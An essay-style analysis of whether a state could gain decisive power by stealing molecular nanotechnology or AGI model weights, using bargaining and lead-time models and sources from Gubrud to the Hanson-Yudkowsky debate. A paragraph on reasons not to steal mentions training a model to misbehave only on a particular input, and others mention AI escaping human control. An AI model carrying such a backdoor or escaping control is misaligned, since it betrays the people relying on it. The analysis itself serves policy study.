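# Whether stealing nanotechnology or general AI could give a state decisive power over others

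## What does it mean to steal a decisive capability?

Some writers on international security think advanced nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let the states that have them dominate the states that don't. Developing either would take years and a great deal of money. Stealing one might be quicker and cheaper, and states have stolen weapons technology before. Whether the thief would gain that kind of power depends partly on the espionage, but more on what the thief can do with the technology afterwards and what everyone else does in the meantime.

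Writers have considered nanotechnology and general AI together since at least 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He treated both as threats to the balance of power, because either could automate arms production and so push roughly equal rivals to build up fast and strike first. He also used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" years before it caught on, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel acknowledges in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Nobody has built the kind of nanotechnology Gubrud had in mind, so claims about its theft rest on argument alone, whereas AI is already on sale and the United States and China accuse each other of stealing it, which provides some evidence for testing claims about AI theft.

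### The technologies

Here, "nanotechnology" means molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by mechanically positioning molecules, rather than existing nanotechnology such as coatings and the fine structures on computer chips. Gubrud took the idea from the books of the engineer K. Eric Drexler. A nanofactory would be a machine that makes large products in this way, including copies of itself. That would make it a replicator, a machine whose numbers double at a fixed interval while materials and energy last. Ten doublings turn one machine into 1,024, and this growth is why replicators interest people who think about war. In 1997 Gubrud wrote that no country led the race to build such machines because no one was close. Much more recently, the blogger pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* still used nanotechnology as the example of something that would need fundamental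 breakthroughs.

AGI means, roughly, AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires systems that match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on their own over long periods. By a low enough standard, AGI already exists, and some prominent computer scientists believe the language models behind chatbots qualify, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. A state that stole such a model would gain a lot of office labour, but not obviously military power. Gubrud's test is more useful for questions of power. He asked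 whether the system could replace a human brain in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that a second such system, unlike a second person, would not need twenty years of education.

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI that only matched skilled people would add labour, which rivals can find elsewhere, but a superintelligence might add inventions that rivals could not make at all. The usual account is that it would arrive through an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI research, which in turn produces better AI. pimpale traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays have had some influence in Washington, expects superintelligence about a year after AGI, according to an unofficial *Summary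 of Situational Awareness*. His 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail* claims that superintelligence will give its holder a decisive military advantage.

The obvious target for someone stealing AI is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The formula for a straight line, y = ax + b, has two such numbers, a and b, and training would adjust them until the line fits the examples. A large modern model works on the same principle with many billions of weights. Anyone with the files that contain them, the matching software and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. According to the same summary of Aschenbrenner's essays, American work on AI safety would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights of an AGI.

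The files contain neither compute (the chips and electricity available for training and running AI) nor tacit knowledge (the practical skill of people and organisations that documents do not convey). A developer can also take abilities without the files through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

### A decisive advantage and a merely large one

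The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its definition as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Such an advantage could lead to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

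The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is very high, and it changes over time. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also distinguishes domination from destruction. A state that could destroy every rival but would be destroyed in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage. Nuclear-armed states protect themselves this way through a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. An advantage that leaves a rival with that ability is not decisive against that rival.

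Large but limited advantages are far more common than decisive ones. In 1991 the United States and its allies routed Iraq with precision weapons, stealth aircraft and satellite reconnaissance, and Pentagon planners spoke of a revolution in military affairs. Gubrud argued that the victory did not show how the same arsenal would perform against an equal, because Iraq had fewer forces, technology a generation old and no allies.

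The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, is a harder case. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and quickly making more. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that American bombers would have had to get through a good air force. Lumifer's objection seems stronger, at least for the first year or so, when the United States had few bombs. If so, its monopoly on the most destructive weapon in existence was a large advantage but not yet a decisive one.

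JoshuaFox gave another example, the Spanish conquests in America, where a few hundred men twice brought down an empire. Other readers answered that the Spaniards also had hostages, many local allies and, by accident, diseases to which they were immune. Bostrom's phrase "and other advantages" covers these. A sixteenth-century thief could have copied a Spanish gun but not the immunity or the alliances, and a modern thief faces a similar problem.

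Bostrom's definition concerns what a state could do and leaves open whether it would. pimpale tightens it for practical use by requiring that an actor have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. The early Cold War shows why someone might include political will. Senior American officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. Still, will and ability are better kept separate when the subject is theft, because a state that has just seen a rival steal something has to plan for what the rival could now do, whatever it believes about the rival's scruples.

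Experts disagree about whether AI could confer this kind of advantage at all, and Amadori and colleagues sort their views into three doctrines. Supporters of the dominance doctrine, including Aschenbrenner, expect the first state with superintelligence to pull ever further ahead because its AI does the AI research, and then to use the AI to design weapons and defences that cheaply neutralise everyone else. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce military technology that lets one state prevail over all others. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect AI to advance as fast as the first group does, but believe nobody will stay in control of the result, so a state that stole it would be endangering itself.

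The stakes of a theft differ greatly between the first two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if AI gives no decisive advantage, falling behind is much less frightening, because the losers could still resist the winner, if necessary by banding together, and might catch up later.

### Copying and capture

Stealing a capability can mean copying it or capturing it, and the two leave the victim in quite different positions. Copying information leaves the victim with everything it had. If an intelligence service copies a model's weights, the developer can still run the model and may not notice the theft. But the victim no longer has sole access, so it loses some or all of its lead, which is the time by which one state has a capability before another. A reader commenting on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave this loss of lead as the main reason for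 disliking espionage.

Capture means taking physical things or people, such as a nanofactory, a data centre or a research team, and it can also deprive the victim of some or all of the capability. How much the victim loses depends on what it has left. A state that loses one of ten equal data centres loses a tenth of its compute, while one that loses its only nanofactory loses the capability until its engineers build another. An engineer who changes sides brings tacit knowledge along, but the colleagues who stay behind still have theirs. A thief can also combine methods by copying an AI's weights and then wrecking the data centres that ran the original. This has much the same effect on the victim as capture, but the thief doesn't have to hold foreign ground.

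Suppose three states are otherwise equally strong, but A has the capability, B steals it, and C does not have it. The table shows which state in each pair has the advantage in two cases. In the first, B copies the capability. In the second, B captures A's only working installation, and A cannot soon rebuild it.

| Pair | Before the theft | B copies | B captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ahead | Rough parity | B ahead |
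| A and C | A ahead | A ahead | Rough parity |
| B and C | Rough parity | B ahead | B ahead |

If B copies A's capability, it gains rough parity with A and possibly dominance over C, so whether the theft gives B "power over others" depends on which others. B does not gain a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because complete world domination would have to include A, which still has everything B copied. This may do little to reassure C, which might stand for most of the world's states.

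Both entries for B in the copying column are uncertain, though. B may fail to dominate C if C has nuclear weapons, if A protects C, or if A gives C the capability too. Parity with A may not last either. B gets only what A had on the day of the theft, so if A keeps improving its system and B can only run the old one, A pulls ahead again. B could also overtake A if A holds back from using the capability, out of caution or principle, and B does not.

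### Four conditions

A theft must meet four conditions to give a state decisive power. This list does not come from any of the sources above and is meant only to organize the question.

1. The thief obtains something that works. Weights without the matching software do not qualify, and neither does a drawing of a nanofactory that nobody has managed to build, however secret the drawing.
2. The thief can run it and extend it with its own resources. For an AI system that means compute and people who understand the model; for a nanofactory it would mean feedstock, energy and engineers. Running it is not enough if the victim keeps improving the original.
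3. The thief can turn it into power that rivals cannot match. Critics whose arguments pimpale collects doubt that intelligence alone gets this far. A new weapon may take physical experiments and a lot of energy, it has to fit into existing forces, and it may fail when somebody first uses it in the field. After a copying theft the condition is harder still, because one rival starts with the same technology.
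4. The thief does all this before rivals catch up or intervene. The more convinced the rivals are that a decisive advantage is coming, the more reason they have to sabotage or attack the project while they can.

Meeting one condition can make others easier to meet. A stolen AGI that met the first could do some of the engineering required for the second and third, and a working replicator would save time on the fourth. A thief that fails to meet one condition may still benefit from the theft, since B might gain decisive power over C without ever matching A.

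## Why would a great power steal or seize the technology?

A government without a decisive technology may fear ending up at the mercy of whoever has it. Most writing on the subject treats this fear as the main motive for theft. How a government acts on that fear depends on who holds the technology and where.

### Three routes

A state that is behind can secretly copy what a rival has. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that stolen model weights could let it close the gap quickly and at minimal cost. It might even choose to stay behind. In the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy that China might adopt. China would let American firms do the pioneering work, steal the results, and count on making better use of them. Attacking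 the American laboratories would then be counterproductive. Mueller doesn't claim that this is Chinese policy.

A government can also take control of a developer on its own territory. The government may want the technology for its armed forces, want to guard it better, or not want anyone else to have it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, and would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A government that believed this would have a reason to take over the developer even if it had no foreign rivals. But the takeover would not help the country catch up with a rival that was ahead, because it would have the same chips and researchers as before, or fewer researchers if some refused to work under military secrecy.

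The usual example of facilities a state might seize abroad is Taiwan's chip plants, which make most of the world's most advanced chips. An invader that took them intact would gain compute and cut off its rivals. A seizure that wrecked the plants would still hurt the rivals that depended on them most, so an invader might see some benefit even in that. Mueller notes that if a war over Taiwan started for other reasons, China or the United States might still attack the other's AI sector. The value of the plants also depends on whether compute will become a decisive resource for national power. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists this among the main open questions.

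The same routes would exist for nanotechnology. A captured chip plant needs replacement parts from abroad, but a nanofactory could in principle make its own parts and then build more nanofactories. Seizing one machine might therefore be enough, although no one has built one yet.

### The argument for racing

The argument for racing to AGI helps explain why coming second might look so frightening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this argument in order to attack it. They define a state as racing when the main purpose of its AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. Copying the technology helps with the first aim, and capturing it can help with both.

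The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Building AGI, or some other very powerful AI, is feasible soon.
2. A state that controls it while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Every other state's security and prosperity depend on which state that is.
4. Some other state is already racing, or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this argument applies to any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage, not only AGI, and it would apply equally well to a nanofactory.

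Under these assumptions, two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by choosing the selfish option whatever the other does, but both do better if neither chooses it than if both do. The numbers below come from the paper, and only their ranking matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

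If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the table understates the dangers of a race. Haste makes it more likely that AI escapes human control, that someone uses it to seize power, or that a frightened rival starts a war. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend would address only the first of these dangers. They therefore cut the result of a mutual race from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the loser, partly because the loser could steal the winner's model. They therefore cut the result of racing alone from 4 to 3, which means that a state that expects the other to hold back gains nothing by racing.

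This result is weaker than it sounds. With the new numbers, racing gives a state 3 or 1 and holding back gives it 3 or 0, so racing still never does worse. The paper accepts that its table favours racing against an opponent that races. It adds that some risks, such as human extinction, may be worse than a rival's victory, which would shift the numbers further against racing. But much of its case depends on the claim that a state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race, which the table cannot show.

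The table also has no row for stealing. A state that holds back gets 0 because it stays behind, but it could catch up if it can copy the winner's system. Theft would then raise the result of holding back and lower the result of racing alone. A state therefore has less reason to race if it is confident in its spies or has no confidence in its own security.

### How racing invites theft

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence undermine the case for it. Supporters of racing have to assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. But then a rival that sees an American project approaching success will understand it too, and will respond. It can spy on the project or attack it.

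The United States gains little from racing if rivals can keep up through espionage, but security tight enough to stop espionage gives rivals that can no longer keep up more reason to use force. Tight security may also make an attack more effective, since a project concentrated in one guarded place is easier to destroy in a single strike.

A rival might not try to steal or seize the technology for one of three reasons, but none is very reassuring. It might not have noticed what is at stake, but in that case there is nobody to race against. It might not know about the project, but the project's electricity use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Or it might hold off because it thinks it can win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

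The argument depends on its borrowed assumptions. If AI improves armies gradually, rivals can keep roughly level by developing it themselves, and they have no deadline for theft or attack. The paper also says that a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap. It cites a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war with the leader. The result shows that players find the logic persuasive, but players do not risk losing real cities.

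Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, because each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it alone races, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text requires this order.) If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Such a low threshold would make cooperation easy, but it depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, *p* has to be above one half.

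They also show how a government could convince itself to build the system despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will choose to build. But this comparison assumes that an American system would prevent China from getting one. If China can steal the system, the American project may be how China gets it, and the authors themselves warn that leaks could make the effort self-defeating.

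### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both do better by settling on terms that roughly match the expected outcome. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that rational states fail to settle for essentially two reasons. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both reasons to the approach of superintelligence and puts more weight on the lack of trust.

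Political scientists call this lack of trust a commitment problem, and it can arise even between states with no bad intentions. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains why. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may fight while it still can.

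A great power might seize the technology because, as Fearon says, it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the region's oil could have bargained hard with countries that needed it. If only one state had AGI, or the plants that made everyone's chips, it might have similar bargaining power.

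A simple model with invented numbers shows how theft changes the calculation. It is adapted from the models of Fearon and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two states compete over a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight now, the declining state wins with probability *q*, and the winner keeps both prizes. If they wait, a later conflict would be over the second prize only, and the declining state would win it with probability *r*. Fighting in either period subtracts *c* from the declining state's gains. Both states know these numbers, care only about average results and value the two periods equally. In the second period, the rising state offers *r* − *c*, which is just enough to avoid a fight. The model assumes that *c* is smaller than *r*, because otherwise the declining state would give up the second prize rather than fight for it.

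If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2*q* − *c*. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it today is the whole current prize, so it gets at most 1 + *r* − *c*. The cost cancels, and the declining state fights when

2*q* − 1 > *r*.

Suppose that *q* is 0.6, and that *r* is only 0.1 because the rising state is about to have AGI. Then 2*q* − 1 is 0.2, which is more than *r*, so the declining state fights even if the rising state offers it everything available today. The rising state would give up more to avoid the war, but the extra could only come from the second prize, and nobody would believe that it would hand that over.

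If the declining state has an even chance of stealing the AGI before the second period, and success would raise *r* to 0.5, the expected value of *r* becomes 0.3. This is more than 0.2, so the declining state waits as long as it gets at least 0.9 of the current prize. If it were offered the whole current prize, any chance of success above one in four would be enough for it to wait.

In this model the prospect of theft prevents a war. Fearon describes a voluntary version, in which a rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength so that others have less reason to attack it. European powers did something like this when one gained territory and let the others take some as compensation. A state that steals the technology takes similar compensation without the rising state's consent.

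The amount war destroys drops out of the formula only because the rising state takes everything that peace saves. In one of Powell's models, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings, so the amount matters a great deal. If *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, then a declining state that cares enough about the future fights when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ has to be above 0.25. If it destroys half, Δ would have to be above 1, which is impossible. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half the prize, so on this model even a huge shift in power wouldn't justify a preventive nuclear war, which leaves theft as a much less destructive way to respond. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the attacker might expect a strike on data centres to stay limited.

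The prospect of theft can also give the state that has AGI a motive for war. If it expects a rival to copy the technology, it expects its relative power to decline. Suppose it would win a war with probability 0.9 today and 0.5 after the theft. Then 2*q* − 1 is 0.8, which is more than 0.5, so by the same formula it fights now. Mueller also notes that a preventive attack might appeal to a state that already had AGI and was determined to keep its advantage.

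In the model, everyone knows whether the theft has succeeded, but a real thief would try to hide it. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows the danger of such secrecy. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because Russia would not have believed mere claims, and revealing the war plans would have spoiled them. Similarly, a state that had secretly copied its rival's AI could not prove its new strength without revealing the theft. If it kept quiet, the victim might go on making demands that the thief no longer had to accept.

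A deal to hand over chip plants could also fail, even if both sides preferred it to war, because whoever gets the plants gains bargaining power and could use it to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, and Fearon says one of its main reasons was that it feared Stalin might use them to press for more. The Winter War followed, though both sides had wanted to avoid it.

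These models are easy to overinterpret. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the First World War, although fear of Russia's growing army made Germany much more willing to risk it. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival's power would fall much less than it does in the model.

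### Reasons not to steal

If the victim discovers the theft, it can fix the weakness that allowed it, and it may retaliate. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, lists penalties for states that break agreed AI safety rules, including tariffs, visa bans and an end to chip exports. The victim could impose the same penalties, which would hurt most if the thief needed the victim's chips to run the stolen system. It might also respond with sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals race, and this surely applies to theft as well, since getting caught stealing a frontier model is strong evidence that a state is racing.

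A stolen model may be unreliable. A developer that expected thieves could leave doctored weights for them to find, or train a model to misbehave only when given a particular input. Even if the thief never found a flaw, suspecting one would make the model less useful, particularly for running weapons. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon similarly argues that commanders who cannot tell an enemy's hacking from an ordinary fault lose confidence in any complex operation. The model might also have dangerous flaws that nobody planted, and a thief without the original research team would be less likely to notice them.

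Even a perfect copy becomes outdated. A state that cannot improve the technology it stole has to steal each new version, and a single improvement in the victim's security could leave it unable to get the next one. The fast follower that Mueller describes runs the same risk.

Rulers also have to consider whether they can trust their own intelligence service with a stolen superintelligence. If Katzke and Futerman are right that superintelligence would give its controllers decisive power at home, the service could use it against the ruler who ordered the theft.

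These reasons against theft matter less the more the thief thinks is at stake. Sanctions and the risk of stealing a doctored model might well deter a state that expects AI to bring some economic and military gains. But a state that believes the alternative is permanent domination by a rival will see lost trade as minor by comparison. Officials who say AI will decide who rules the world therefore make theft harder to deter.

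### What Washington and Beijing say and do

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. At the end of that year Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy, and that most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Company leaders have been blunter about military aims. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and they argue that such language gives China and Russia good reason to worry.

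The two governments' actions looked less like a race, at least in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers published the weights of many frontier models. A state that believed it was in a race for survival would hardly allow developers to publish weights. Publication also removes much of the motive for theft, since anyone can download the weights.

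American security experts also disagree about what is coming. Pruet and colleagues (February 2026) interviewed senior national security leaders and found none who felt confident that they could predict AI's effects or knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. OpenAI sells AI and has an interest in how governments see it, but this finding doesn't make its product look better.

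Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources showed China racing to build AGI. This is consistent with Beijing caring more about putting AI to wide use than about reaching AGI first, but does not prove it. Public statements would not reveal a secret programme, but the concentration of chips and money might, because a project on that scale would be hard to hide.

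A preference for wide use would reduce China's reason to race, but not its reason to steal the technology. The fast follower in Mueller's chapter expects to gain because it can use AI better than the country that invented it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it, and less on the technology itself. A state that is good at absorbing new technology could therefore get more out of a stolen model than its owner does.

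## When does a head start become decisive?

In the last section's model, a state went to war because its rival's AGI was about to cut the state's chance of winning to 0.1, an invented number. The power a state gains by having a technology first depends on how long its lead lasts and how fast the technology grows during that time, so a four-month lead could be worth very little or a great deal.

### The arithmetic of a lead

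Suppose two states use the same technology, and whatever it gives them (machines, weapons, research) doubles every *d*. The leader starts with one unit, so after a time *t* it has 2^(*t*/*d*) units. The follower starts later by *L*, so it has 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). Dividing the first number by the second gives the ratio between them:

2^(*L*/*d*)

The *t* cancels, so the ratio depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead. It stays the same for as long as both sides keep doubling, although the leader's margin in units keeps growing.

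In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud suggested that replicators might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, and that each generation a state fell behind would put it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces. He didn't specify a lead, but at that rate a one-hour lead would be four generations. The table compares this case with two AI cases, whose leads and doubling times are assumed.

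| Case | Lead | Doubling time | Doublings in the lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicators | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| AI, slower growth | 4 months | 4 months | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| AI, much faster growth | 4 months | 2 weeks | about 8.7 | about 400 to 1 |

The AI rows make most sense as the amount of useful research and engineering each state gets from its systems, because nobody can count AI capability the way one could count replicators.

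The formula does not determine what ratio would be decisive. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one imbalance in deployed hardware might assure the success of a surprise attack, though a rival with nuclear missiles might deter a state that had sixteen times as many drones. For any given ratio, the required lead is proportional to the doubling time. A 16-to-1 advantage requires a lead of one hour if the technology doubles every fifteen minutes, eight weeks if it doubles every two weeks, and sixteen months if it doubles every four months.

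Doubling can't go on forever. Suppose each state has enough material and energy for about a trillion replicators, which is forty doublings from a single machine. The leader gets there after ten hours and has to stop. The follower, an hour behind, has a sixteenth as many but is still doubling. The ratio drops to 8 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 2 to 1, and after eleven hours the two are level. The leader's advantage is both large as a ratio and close to its peak in numbers for about an hour. Both states know that the leader has to act quickly if it means to use that advantage.

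The ratio shrinks this way only if both states face the same limit and neither can take the other's share. If they draw on the same resources, the leader has sixteen of every seventeen machines when those resources run out, and the follower can't catch up by waiting. Gubrud expected that once rivals had used up their own resources, they would compete for more in the oceans and in space, where a temporary advantage could become a lasting one.

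He also expected the first replicators to be slower and to need special feedstocks and controlled surroundings, such as vats of fluid. If they doubled once a week, a state with an hour's lead would have less than half a percent more of them.

Gubrud doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate. He argued that the cost of being early rises steeply, so even a country that spent lavishly would gain a few years at most. But a few years is an enormous lead if a build-up takes a day. His conclusion therefore depends more on his other reasons, which were that nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack for some time and that democratic leaders would probably not start an unprovoked war.

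### What theft changes

A thief that copies the technology cuts the lead, *L*, to the age of the copy plus the time needed to get it running. If it steals today's version and runs it tomorrow, the lead almost disappears. If the copy is three months old when it starts running and the technology doubles every four months, the victim is still ahead by about 1.7 to 1.

Theft does not by itself make the two sides grow at the same rate. Suppose they start level, but the victim doubles every two months and the thief every four, perhaps because the thief has fewer chips. After eight months the victim has doubled four times and the thief twice, so the victim has 16 units and the thief has 4. The victim is ahead by 4 to 1, and after sixteen months it is ahead by 16 to 1. In general, if *v* is the victim's doubling time and *h* is the thief's, the ratio after a time *t* is

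2^(*t*/*v* − *t*/*h*)

If the thief steals the latest version every eight months, the ratio returns to 1 each time and never rises above 4. If the victim fixes its security after the first theft, the ratio keeps rising until the victim reaches some limit.

The thief might also grow faster than the victim. In his Situational Awareness essays, Aschenbrenner worries that China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion, and reach superintelligence first by being less careful than the United States. Suppose the theft gives the thief half the victim's capability, but the thief's capability then doubles every month while the victim's doubles every two months. The thief catches up after two months and then pulls ahead.

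Beyond the better position a state gains by stealing weights, stealing methods could also increase its growth rate. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could pass on the key methods in an hour-long call. He grants that large training runs take tacit knowledge, but argues that Chinese developers already have it because they have trained large models of their own. If he is right, a state could shorten its doubling time by stealing methods alone.

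A lead also gives its holder time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development. In the model, a follower that breaks the agreement must first erase the leader's advantage, and the leader can respond in the meantime. A successful theft could use up most of that time before the leader noticed it.

### When growth speeds itself up

The lead formula assumes a constant doubling time, and an intelligence explosion would break that assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell when this happens. It defines algorithmic efficiency by how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. The test is how much faster efficiency improves when it is already 1% higher, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed.

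If the pace of improvement also rises by 1% when efficiency rises by 1%, growth is exponential and the lead formula holds. If the pace rises by less than 1%, because new ideas get harder to find, percentage growth slows and a fixed lead in time gives a smaller and smaller advantage. For example, if efficiency grows with the square of time, a four-month lead gives a ratio of 4 to 1 eight months after the leader starts, but only about 1.2 to 1 after forty months.

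If the pace rises by more than 1%, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger advantage over time. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose efficiency first doubles in four months, then in two, then in one, and so on. When a follower four months behind starts, the leader is ahead by 2 to 1. Three and a half months later, the leader is ahead by 9 to 1. The leader's efficiency would become infinite after eight months, which is impossible, so something must end the acceleration before then. By that point, the leader may already have been far enough ahead for long enough to make its lead decisive.

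Most of the disagreement about decisive leads is over whether to expect this kind of growth. People who think a lead of a few months could be enough generally expect it, or at least very short doubling times.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about such leads on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky noted that computers help people build better computers, yet no country had used this to take over the world. He argued that this was because a computing project buys its chips and electricity from outside, so it can't make them improve faster, and it gets the same improvements that its suppliers sell to others.

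A nanofactory that made its own parts, solar cells and more nanofactories would depend far less on outside suppliers. Its owner could use each improvement to make the next one without putting it on a market where rivals could buy it too. Improvements would also take effect sooner. Today, a battery that stores 50% more energy in a laboratory may never reach a factory. Yudkowsky argued that if nanofactories could rebuild everything at once, the same laboratory result could set off a military crisis within minutes. He concluded that races become less stable as a technology produces more of its own inputs, even when the rivals start out level.

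One of Yudkowsky's thought experiments resembles a theft. He guessed that if somebody sent a modern computer back to 1950, the Soviet Union could not have used it to conquer the world, because the power of computing depends on chip factories that did not exist yet. A nanofactory that arrived with a library of designs might be enough, since it would bring its factories with it. Yudkowsky stressed that replicators alone don't let anyone govern the world, and that without the designs, a week's lead might be far too short to design and debug the weapons.

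Yudkowsky also gave a reason why nobody might get such a lead, which is that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 50% of its own parts, then 90%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. It can multiply only as fast as someone supplies the chip, so the doubling formula doesn't apply yet. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, others might have machines that could do so from prepared feedstock, and every country would still have its old weapons. Yudkowsky was willing to believe in a gradual path like this, mainly because design would stay hard even after manufacturing became easy. He thought the resulting world would still be less stable than ours.

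Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its best tools secret and uses them to make better tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed something similar for computers in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of almost everyone, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped him much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

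Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead tends to be larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if each win helps the winner win again. Information leaks, shared standards and trade between competitors tend to make it smaller. Trade does this because a winner that buys its inputs from rivals shares its gains with them. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted the list but wanted to add the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant, and did not see why AIs would have more of this advantage than human teams with good tools.

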